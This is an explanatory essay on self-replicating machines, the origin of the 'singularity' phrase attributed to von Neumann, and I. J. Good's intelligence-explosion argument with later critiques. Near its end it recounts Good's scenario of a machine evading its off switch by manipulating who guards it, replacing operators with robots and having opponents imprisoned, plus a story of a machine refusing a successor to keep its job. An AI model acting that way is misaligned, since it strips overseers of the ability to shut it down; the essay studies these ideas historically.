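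Von Neumann had deliberately avoided this scale because he thought the work would get stuck in chemistry, and something like that happened. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that an assembler's fingers would be too thick to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had proposed guiding whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, rather than picking up atoms one by one. The ribosome shows that Smalley's objection can't rule out all programmable construction with molecules, but it is far from a machine that makes nearly anything, since it makes only chains of amino acids, in water, with a cell to support it.

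Drexler later decided that self-replicating assemblers were unnecessary. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix proposed fixed factories full of specialized molecular tools, which could make the parts of another factory but could not survive or copy themselves outside. Manufacturing could still grow quickly this way without a self-contained machine like von Neumann's.

### What people have built

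Freitas and Gilbreath list milestones on the way to a general product factory. The first is a system that copies itself from finished parts and subassemblies, and the second also makes a useful product. Later systems start from prepared materials, such as metal stock, and still later ones from raw materials. In the most trivial case, a robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Most physical demonstrations are closer to this trivial case than to the lunar factory.

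In the late 1950s, the geneticist Lionel Penrose built replicators out of shaped wooden blocks. When he shook loose blocks in a tray, they bumped into each other without joining. If he added a pair already hooked together, it tilted the blocks beside it so that they hooked together in the same way. At about the same time, the chemist Homer Jacobson built a replicator from toy railway carriages. A pair of different carriages parked on a siding operated the points so that a matching pair assembled on the next siding. Both men supplied the parts and the energy for replication, and Jacobson also supplied the track.

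In *Self-Reproducing Machines* (2005), Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University reported a robot made of four identical cubes stacked in a tower, each about ten centimetres wide. Each cube has two halves that can swivel, and electromagnets on its faces let it grip or release its neighbours. To copy itself, the tower bends over, sets down its top cube, then picks up more cubes and stacks them on the first. The growing copy helps to complete itself because the original can't reach the top. Copying takes about two and a half minutes.

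The researchers had to place new cubes at fixed points, and the table supplied the electricity. Each new cube already contained a motor, magnets and the complete program for replication. The robot therefore never had to build a mechanism or copy a description, the two jobs that von Neumann gave to A and B. It did show that a machine can reliably assemble its own structure from a few ready-made modules, the first milestone. Copying software onto an existing computer duplicates only a description, whereas constructing a machine also means producing the hardware that carries out the description.

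RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and colleagues developed at the University of Bath, makes more of its own parts from raw material but does less of its own assembly. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second one, about half of the machine's parts, not counting fasteners. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled everything by hand. The design has spread widely, but it relies on people for these steps.

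*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), by Sam Kriegman and colleagues, describes the closest living counterpart to the kinematic model. The researchers put small clusters of frog cells into a dish of loose frog cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new clusters that repeated the process. Replication usually stopped within a generation or two, but a computer-designed, C-shaped parent kept it going for up to four. The clusters find their parts by bumping into them, as von Neumann's machine does. But the parts were already very capable, because the researchers supplied living cells with the machinery to stick together and develop. The clusters also have no separate description to pass on, so there is no obvious way for them to inherit an improvement.

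### Robots that build robots

The NASA team remarked that an industrialized country is already a self-replicating "organism" of people and machines. At the time, the Japanese company Fanuc was preparing to open a plant where robots, overseen by about 100 supervisors, would build other robots. Freitas and Zachary expected a feedback loop in which robots make robots cheaper, so people use more of them, including to make robots. Recent work on an "industrial explosion" considers the limiting case, in which machines do all the work.

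In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all the work people do but technology otherwise stood still. Binder uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it holds. The mix of industries that grows fastest when it reinvests everything it produces could double its output roughly every year.

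This method comes from von Neumann's 1937 model of a growing economy, not from his automata. It gives the highest rate at which a set of industries can expand together when each uses the others' products. The simplest case has only one industry. If equipment worth 100 produces new equipment worth 95 in a year while 15 wears out, the stock grows at a rate of 80 per cent a year, and with continuous reinvestment it doubles in a little over ten months. No single machine has to copy itself, because closure is required only of the economy as a whole. This avoids the hardest problem of the lunar factory but requires a very large "seed".

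The present economy can't manufacture more workers, but robots would remove that limit. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in six weeks. Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, however, and changing it would take time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

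| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Half of output goes to consumption | About 20 months |
| Solar or nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, at present costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Production methods redesigned for cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The shortest times come from *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which assumes that industry removes offices and drivers' cabs, uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and revives older methods that needed more labour and less machinery. Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If each unit of equipment produces two more a year, the stock doubles about every four months when new units start work at once, and about every seven when they take six months to install. Making the equipment twice as productive cuts the doubling time to two months without the delay,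 but only to five with it.

In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of a week. Their sequence starts with AI directing human workers, continues with autonomous replicators, and ends with the atomically precise manufacturing that Drexler described. A weekly doubling depends on technology that nobody has built yet, so it is much more speculative than Binder's figure.

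Binder's figure also has weak points. Binder answers the objection that machines may not be able to do everything by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is equivalent to 95 per cent closure, with human labour as the input supplied from outside. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, after which the supply of people limits growth again. Binder expects that the remaining tasks will probably have been automated by then. That may well be true, but it makes the calculation depend on new inventions, which it was supposed not to need.

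Computer chips are another possible bottleneck, as they were for the lunar factory. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* doubted that such a complicated industry, with such long lead times, could double every year. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that extra production capacity can make up for the delays, but that a chip shortage could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in the tables. The small share is weak reassurance in any case, because robots can't run without chips.

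Raw materials look like a less serious constraint. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost slow growth very little. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of what remains. Another commenter asked who would buy all these goods. Binder answered that countries and companies would reinvest to keep up with their rivals, but this is a prediction about people's choices and can't be established from the tables.

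The explosion in these estimates is exponential growth, with a doubling time set by the production methods. Better methods shorten the doubling time once, so it would keep shrinking only if the machines or their owners kept inventing better methods.

### Musk's "von Neumann machine"

Elon Musk has made the boldest recent claim to be building a self-replicating machine. In early February 2026, according to Finviz (2026), he predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus would become the first von Neumann machine, able to found a civilization unaided on any suitable planet. In June he answered a question about whether his rocket company SpaceX should build a replicating probe. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) quotes his reply that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one. (The name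 is confusing, because "von Neumann machine" also means an ordinary stored-program computer.)

According to the website Webull, Musk said that about a million robots and a gigawatt of solar power could replicate "entirely from local materials" on any large enough planet or moon. He was claiming full closure with one kilowatt of power per robot. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that a working humanoid robot uses about one kilowatt, so the robots would consume the whole supply and leave nothing for smelting metal or making chips and solar cells. NASA's seed needed 1.7 megawatts to make just 100 tons of equipment a year. The robots could build more power stations, but they would first have to bring or build a great deal of other machinery.

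Optimus is still at an earlier stage. Musk said in October that Tesla lacked training data for it and needed 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots practising (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). In December he predicted that a very useful version would be made at scale by about the end of 2027. KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* reports that some basic features are unfinished and that the hands are proving difficult. RJ Scaringe, who chairs a rival robot company, objects to the human shape because every additional joint needs its own motor, gearbox and electronics. A machine that has to make its own parts would have to manufacture all of these too. Tesla doesn't yet have enough chips and components for large-scale production even on Earth, where it can buy them from other companies.

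## Ulam's report of a singularity in human history

Von Neumann owes his place in the history of the singularity to a sentence written by Ulam. It appears on the fifth page of Ulam's memorial article, among recollections of how von Neumann talked with his friends.

Ulam recalled that von Neumann knew that mathematicians judge work partly by its beauty, and once worried that civilization might stop valuing abstract science. Ulam quoted him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". In the next sentence, Ulam wrote that "one conversation centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on "changes in the mode of human life". This "gives the appearance" of coming close to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The paragraph ends there, and the next is about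 von Neumann's sense of humour.

Ulam gave no date or place for the conversation, used no quotation marks and did not name the speaker. Von Neumann may not have used the word "singularity". The verb "gives" is in the present tense, so the second half of the sentence could be Ulam's own comment on their discussion. But the article is about von Neumann, and the preceding sentence reports one of his worries, so the more natural reading is that he held the view or at least shared it. Ulam mentioned neither self-reproducing machines nor machine intelligence.

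Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam had drafted the passage by 30 December 1957, less than eleven months after von Neumann's death. That day he sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study. He called it tentative, said he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, and asked what to leave out or add. Oppenheimer answered on 9 January that he would not change a word. The singularity sentence is on the eighth page of the draft, worded exactly as in print, but Ulam revised the text around it. A few lines earlier, for example, "powers of divination" became "powers of intuition".

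Ulam wrote the sentence while his memories of von Neumann were fairly fresh, but the conversation could have taken place at any time in their 25-year friendship. Later writers usually place it in the 1950s. This is a guess, though a plausible one, because von Neumann published an essay on accelerating technology in 1955.

### Poles and essential singularities

A growth curve whose doubling times keep halving has a singularity at the date when it becomes infinite. The simplest such curve is 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is that date. It equals 1 when T is a year away, 10 when T is a tenth of a year away, and 365 when T is a day away. After T, the formula gives negative values, which make no sense for a number of people or machines.

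"Essential singularity" is a narrower term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has two parts, so it corresponds to a point on a plane, with the ordinary numbers along a horizontal line. On a plane, one can approach a point from any direction. The function 1/z has a pole at z = 0, which means that its size grows without limit as z approaches 0 from any direction. The singularity of 1/(T − t) is also a pole. Poles are fairly mild singularities because multiplication can remove them. For example, multiplying 1/(T − t) by (T − t) gives 1, which has no singularity.

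No multiplication of this kind removes an essential singularity, however often one repeats it. The standard example is e^(1/z), where e is about 2.718. Its behaviour near zero depends on the direction of approach:

| Distance from zero | Size of 1/z, from any direction | Size of e^(1/z), from the right | From the left | From directly above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.000045 | 1 |
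| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 |

As the input approaches zero from above, the function's value stays at size 1 but moves around a circle faster and faster. Near zero, the function takes every value except 0 infinitely many times. For example, it equals 5 at a point about 0.15 from zero, at another about 0.08 away, and at infinitely many points closer in. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that every function with an essential singularity takes every value infinitely many times near that singularity, with at most one exception.

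Ulam almost certainly had the mathematical meaning of "essential singularity" in mind. On the next page, he described von Neumann's forecasts of political events as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. A forecast made this way could not be extended to an essential singularity, because the function approaches no single value there. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society in mathematical terms, often ironically, so the remark may have been partly a joke.

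The technical meaning fits the rest of the sentence badly, though. History approaches a date from one side only, and from that side e^(1/(T − t)) just grows much faster than 1/(T − t). The strange behaviour appears only when the point can be approached from other directions. An essential singularity also need not be the end of anything, since e^(1/z) is smooth on the far side of zero. Both men also used "essential" in its everyday sense. Ulam mentioned "the essential consequences" of a bomb design in the same article, and von Neumann wrote in 1955 of "an essential safety factor".

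Neither Ulam nor von Neumann named a quantity that would become infinite or gave an equation for it. "Singularity" is probably a mathematician's figure of speech for a break in history beyond which people cannot predict events by extending present trends. The curve many later readers have pictured, such as 1/(T − t), rises to infinity at a pole, which by definition is not an essential singularity.

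### The essay of 1955

Von Neumann published his own views on accelerating technology in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). According to The Free Press, Fortune magazine asked prominent Americans, including the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, to imagine the country in 1980, and most expected a fabulous future. Von Neumann, who had recently joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, was much gloomier. He thought the Earth was becoming too small for its technology.

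Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, better controls and faster communications, each of which made the others more effective. These changes made work faster, but human reaction times and habits hardly changed. People therefore used the extra speed mostly to take on larger tasks rather than finish the same ones sooner. For example, if an army can move ten times as fast, a general can plan a month's campaign over a much wider area. States, companies and markets grew accordingly, and this growth absorbed the tensions that new technology created.

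Von Neumann thought this kind of expansion had nearly reached its limit, the size of the Earth. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat. With nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He expected that by 1980 the crisis would go far beyond any earlier one, and wrote that nobody could say how it would end.

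In the most unusual part of the essay, von Neumann wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. If dust from the 1883 Krakatoa eruption had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present, and another fifteen degrees of warming would probably melt the ice of Greenland and Antarctica.

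Von Neumann thought people could change the climate on purpose by spreading very thin layers of coloured material on ice fields, which would make the ice reflect less sunlight and melt. This would cost about as much as building a railway system. The main difficulty was predicting the effects, but he expected that to become possible soon and deliberate intervention to begin within a few decades. Such intervention would bind nations' affairs together more closely than the threat of nuclear war had, because a change in the Arctic might alter the weather in temperate regions. It could also lead to forms of climatic warfare that nobody had yet imagined.

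Von Neumann opposed banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that even military secrecy works for only about five years. A ban would also need a world authority so powerful that, if it existed, the international problem would already be solved. He thought abolishing war would be a better solution, but doubted that the desire for it would last once memories of the last war faded.

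"For progress there is no cure," von Neumann wrote. He recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", along with new political forms, and ended by listing the human qualities required: patience, flexibility and intelligence. He still thought that humanity had a built-in ability to come through such tests "after varying amounts of trouble". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that although the examples are mostly nuclear weapons and climate control, von Neumann meant the argument to apply to technology in general. The text supports this, because he located the danger in technological power itself and not in any one invention.

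Like Ulam's sentence, the essay discusses accelerating technology and its effect on human life. Von Neumann also warned that the social effects of new technology are impossible to predict and that most first guesses about them are wrong. But he did not write of a singularity or of a point after which human affairs could not continue. The crisis he described also does not depend on a special kind of growth, because any technology whose reach keeps expanding will eventually cover the whole Earth, whether it expands steadily, exponentially or faster.

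Von Neumann gave a growth rate in *Defense in Atomic War*, a short article from about the same time. He estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in ten years, which he found astounding. But this growth is exponential and has no singularity, and he drew no conclusion from it about machines becoming intelligent.

### The missing link to automata

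Von Neumann's use of the word "explosive" is weak evidence that the singularity was connected to his argument that machines above a certain complexity can build more complex ones. He called that process "explosive" if properly arranged, and Ulam's sentence concerns acceleration, but von Neumann also used the word for other things. In the 1955 essay, he applied it to progress in control and communication, and to the variety of progress in general. When he discussed automation there, he described computers that would run factories and help with planning, and didn't mention machines that reproduce or design other machines.

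Ulam did not connect the singularity to von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, though he was better placed than almost anyone to do so, having suggested the grid of cells it used. He covered automata thirty pages after the singularity sentence, in a single paragraph that refers readers to a separate article by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Ulam's comments on the 1955 essay are about the climate.

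Ulam did connect nuclear energy with great upheaval. He wrote that von Neumann strongly believed it would change society more profoundly than any discovery "in the previous history of the race". He also reported that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. Nuclear energy is therefore the best-documented candidate if one technology dominated the conversation, although the phrase "changes in the mode of human life" suggests something broader than war.

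The phrase "history of the race" occurs both here and in the singularity sentence, whereas von Neumann wrote of "the human species" in his 1955 essay. This suggests that the wording is Ulam's, though two occurrences are weak evidence. Von Neumann may still have seen a connection between his automata and the future he discussed with Ulam, but this is an inference, because the connection appears in neither Ulam's article nor the essay.

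### How a paraphrase became a quotation

When Vinge cited the passage in 1993, he wrote that Ulam had "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" it. Vinge correctly presented the wording as a paraphrase, but he attributed the remark to von Neumann, while Ulam had not said who made it.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil went further in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put Ulam's words in quotation marks, wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" them, and cut the part about changes in human life. He then credited von Neumann with two observations, acceleration and singularity, and explained the first as exponential growth, though Ulam had not specified any kind of growth. On the previous page, Kurzweil acknowledged that the growth rates he expected would, strictly speaking, stay finite.

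Removing the opening words "One conversation centered on" and making small changes to the grammar turns Ulam's report into what reads like a direct quotation. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, found a version of this kind in a Forbes article, which changed "gives" to "give" and credited the result to von Neumann in 1958. Smith noted that von Neumann had died in 1957. The 1958 date is that of Ulam's article. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* names Ulam as the source but places the conversation in 1958, after von Neumann's death.

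The error persists. In June 2026, Global Advisors (2026) printed the sentence as a quotation attributed to "John von Neumann – Mathematician", with its opening rewritten in square brackets and no mention of Ulam beside it.

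## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Ulam's sentence does not include a cause for the break in history. Turing had already suggested a possible one in a 1951 talk called *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. Once machines began to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. lukeprog lists the talk as an early source for the idea that machine takeover might quickly follow machine intelligence. Turing pointed out that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, which explains why they might learn more than people do. Good argued instead that a machine that designs machines better than people can will design a better machine.

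Good worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, from May 1941. In Banks's *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), he recalled that he and Turing discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess there, and that he kept visiting Turing to play Go after Turing moved to other work. He was speaking fifty years later and gave no details, so it isn't clear whether either of them had thought of an intelligence explosion at the time. Good's expectations for computers were modest just after the war, when he believed that one machine would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles.

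### Four versions, 1951 to 1965

Good published the idea in stages, starting with a 1951 review of a book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had kept an open mind about whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good (1951) argued that if future machines could do this, existing ones presumably could too, given a suitable program and a supply of random numbers. He thought a machine "so nearly human (or perhaps superhuman)" might become a modern oracle, and that it would probably go from man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming".

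Good cited this review in 1962 and 1965 as an earlier statement of the explosion, but he didn't say in it that a machine able to program itself would write a better program, or that the better program would write one better still.

Good described the explosion in a lecture at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that was supposed to learn to tell shapes apart without being programmed with the differences. Most of the lecture is about brains and neurons. Near the end, Good said that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine". An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and people would no longer need to work. He said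 the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did, so it was important to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

Earlier in the lecture, Good had defined learning in a way that has the same structure as his argument for the explosion. Something with an aim learns if experience leads it to make changes that tend to improve its procedure. Its method of making those changes is also a procedure, which Good called type II, and it can improve that as well, "and so on". For example, a chess player who has learned a better opening might also find a better way to study openings, which would improve the type II procedure and help the player find the next opening sooner. Good applied this definition to the layers of the brain's cortex and didn't connect it with machines that design machines, though it describes the feedback more exactly than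 his remarks on the explosion do.

Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would not be very useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His premise about critical size has not held up well, since machines proved useful for many kinds of mental work long before they could match general human ability.

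In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route to the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms existed for only about a million of those years. He therefore thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine at the level of a baby would cost many times as much, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

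| Version | What sets off the change | What follows | Good's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, 1951 | A machine that does its own programming | It becomes man's intellectual superior | None |
| Lecture, 1958 | A machine "good enough" to design a better one | An "explosion"; machines take over science and technology | About 1972 to 1988 |
| Essay, 1962 | A machine at Newton's level or above that knows its own construction | "Explosive development in science" | 1978 |
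| Paper, 1965 | A machine that far surpasses every person | An "intelligence explosion" | Probably before 2001 |

(The dates for 1958 come from his guess of twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2".)

Good wrote of an explosion in science in 1962, but by 1965 he was describing an explosion of intelligence itself. He explained in a note in 1962 that "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He gave no growth curve for either explosion, so it is unclear from these texts whether the growth would be exponential or approach a finite-time singularity.

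### The argument of 1965, step by step

The famous version takes up one paragraph of a long paper, most of which concerns how brains store meaning and recall it. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, ran several steps together there. Separated, they are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
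2. People will build one.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
5. Those machines could design better ones again, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

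The first step is a definition, so it can't be false, though it might describe something nobody can build. The third is hard to deny. The fourth seems to follow from these two. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is far better at design than they are, so it should be able to design something better than itself.

But Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large organization using the work of earlier generations would design such a machine. A machine could be better at design than any individual engineer and still be worse than ten thousand engineers with a library. Good's 1962 essay offers a basis for a reply. In it, he expected machines to link up and act as a single machine, without the "slow medium of speech" that holds back human committees. This reply is reasonable, but it means the explosion would start with a group of machines, which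 would cost more than one.

Good left most of step 5 unstated. The step holds only if each machine improves on the last by enough, and soon enough, for the improvements to add up to a large gain.

Good attached the condition in step 6 to the "last invention" and not to the explosion, which on his account would happen whether or not the machine was docile. The condition is also odd, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it. They could rely on the answer only if they already had reason to trust the machine, since one that was not docile could also give advice. In the conclusions of the same paper, Good repeated the "last invention" claim without the condition. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that later writers usually leave it out too.

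### Double the cost, and a very large neural network

In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine only as intelligent as a man would be bad value, but he thought it "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

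The argument needs this claim to get from a human-level machine to the first ultraintelligent one, but Good gave little support for it. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a man, at ten dollars each, would cost a hundred billion dollars. Doubling the budget would buy twice as many neurons, but he gave no evidence that this would be enough. The step from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton may well require little extra hardware, since geniuses have brains much like everyone else's, but an ultraintelligent machine must by definition far surpass any man, including Newton. Good himself mentioned that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If no whales are, the number of neurons can't be what matters most.

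Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as John Maynard Keynes, whom an economist had valued at no less than £100,000 million. He called this amount a "megakeynes" but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

Good expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. Computers would soon switch perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, but the five billion or so neurons of the human cortex work in parallel, which computers of the time hardly did. He suggested linking artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, tuned more closely for a stronger connection. Each connection would have one of a fixed set of strengths, with a small chance of moving up a step after successful use or down a step after long disuse. If the chances were large, the network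 would change too quickly to be useful. People would teach the machine as they teach a child, with reward and punishment, and an ordinary computer alongside it would do the more formal work.

The radio links weren't adopted, but large neural networks did become the main way to build capable AI, and developers train them partly by reinforcement. Good was less accurate about timing, since he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and they did not. This suggests that he underestimated the difficulty of step 2, but it has no bearing on steps 3 to 5, which concern what happens once the machine exists.

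### Improvement by design and improvement by chance

Von Neumann's machine and Good's both need a description of their own construction. In the basic scheme, von Neumann's machine only follows and copies that description, so any improvement has to come from a random change or from someone outside. Good's machine has to understand the description to improve it.

Good drew a similar distinction in 1958. Evolution had needed a vast time and a whole planet to produce a brain, which was an obvious objection to building an artificial one within decades. Good answered that evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas people can control artificial selection intelligently. A designer can reject most possible tapes as useless without building from them. How much labour this saves depends on how well the designer judges designs, and Good's argument assumes that a more intelligent machine judges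 better.

Von Neumann's self-replication and Good's intelligence explosion do not require each other. Von Neumann's machine reproduces without any intelligence, and intelligence would not help it to copy a tape. Good's machine does not need to copy itself or build anything. It could give a design to a human-run factory, or improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". Von Neumann's complexity threshold concerns what a machine can build from a given description, not whether it can think of a better one, which is the subject of Good's argument.

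Copying would still help Good's machine. If the machine is a program, people can run thousands of copies at once as a team of designers.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one above that level, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise assumes that no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle prevents it. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much slower than the short transition Good had in mind.

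The second premise plays the same role as Good's claim about double the cost, but it doesn't depend on any particular price. Chalmers argued that if people reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, then extending it further should take them past that level. Bowden's "usual method" doesn't qualify, because it produces human brains and can't be extended to produce better ones. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might not qualify either, because someone could do it without understanding how the brain works. Learning and artificial evolution are better candidates.

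The third premise corresponds to Good's step 5 and rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that the first machine above human level scores 100 for design ability and each machine designs a successor that scores 10 per cent more. The tenth successor scores 259 and the twenty-fifth more than 1,000. If the gain instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each successor, every machine still designs a better one, but no score ever reaches 122. Good's step 4 is true in both cases, but the machines leave people far behind only in the first. The definition of ultraintelligence doesn't settle which case is closer to reality, which would have to be measured.

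### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that there is no single scale of intelligence. He described intelligence as a collection of different abilities, so that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it more intelligent than a person.

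Good's definition partly avoids the problem of how to combine scores on different intellectual activities, because a machine that beats everyone at every activity comes out ahead however the scores are combined. The problem returns when one machine designs a "better" one, because the second machine might be stronger at some things and weaker at others, including design.

Chalmers tried to make the argument without treating intelligence as a single quantity. He assumed only that some ability, most obviously design skill, helps a system create others with more of that ability, and that it goes together with other abilities people care about. This works, but it replaces one assumption with two, and the second could fail. Machines could become steadily better at designing machine designers without becoming much better at medicine or politics, and the explosion would then be narrower than the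 one Good described.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a somewhat more intelligent brain would not necessarily be better at designing brains. He pointed out that no human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself, though civilization might, using tools and knowledge that billions of people have built up. This is again the difference between what one person and an organization can do, and Chollet is right that Good's definition doesn't account for it.

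Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) had already given part of an answer. An AI running on ordinary computers could add hardware, and could improve its software by continuing its human engineers' work, starting from what their organization already knew. They also denied that human intelligence is a natural ceiling. It is the lowest level that has produced a civilization, and physical laws allow much more processing power than a brain has. There is therefore probably room above the human level, though this doesn't tell us how hard it would be to get there.

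Good had himself considered whether intelligence has a ceiling. In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size, natural or artificial, might run into "insuperable problems of organisation" and become mentally unbalanced, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred more mundane explanations, such as that a larger head would make people top-heavy, which would not limit a machine. He thought the odds were against a ceiling, but if there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way to remove it.

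A different limit, according to an editorial note printed after the essay, is that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. This also applies to design if better designs depend on long experiments as well as thought.

Chalmers considered obstacles of this kind but thought that motives and circumstances were more likely to stop an explosion. People might choose not to build the machines, or the machines might not want to build successors. Good had come across the second possibility in a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could enlarge itself instead. This answers the objection for a machine that wants to survive, but not for one with no interest in becoming more intelligent.

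### The off switch, and Good's later pessimism

Good continued to think about control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

Some people had suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good described how this could fail. The machine could recommend that its operators be well paid and be older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed if necessary. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

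For most of this story the machine uses no force. It gives advice that people find convenient, and the switch stays within reach, but eventually nobody is willing or able to use it. The story assumes that the machine wants to stay on and that people take its advice on who should guard it. The second assumption is awkward for Good, because his 1965 condition also relies on people taking the machine's advice about how to control it. In 1982 he was still drawn to the idea of seeking its advice. Philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, he wrote, so one approach "that cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them.

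The evidence that Good ended as a pessimist comes from one document, a short autobiography in the third person that, according to Barrat, he wrote in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award. Good had opened the 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In the autobiography he recalled this sentence and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He wrote that he thought "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

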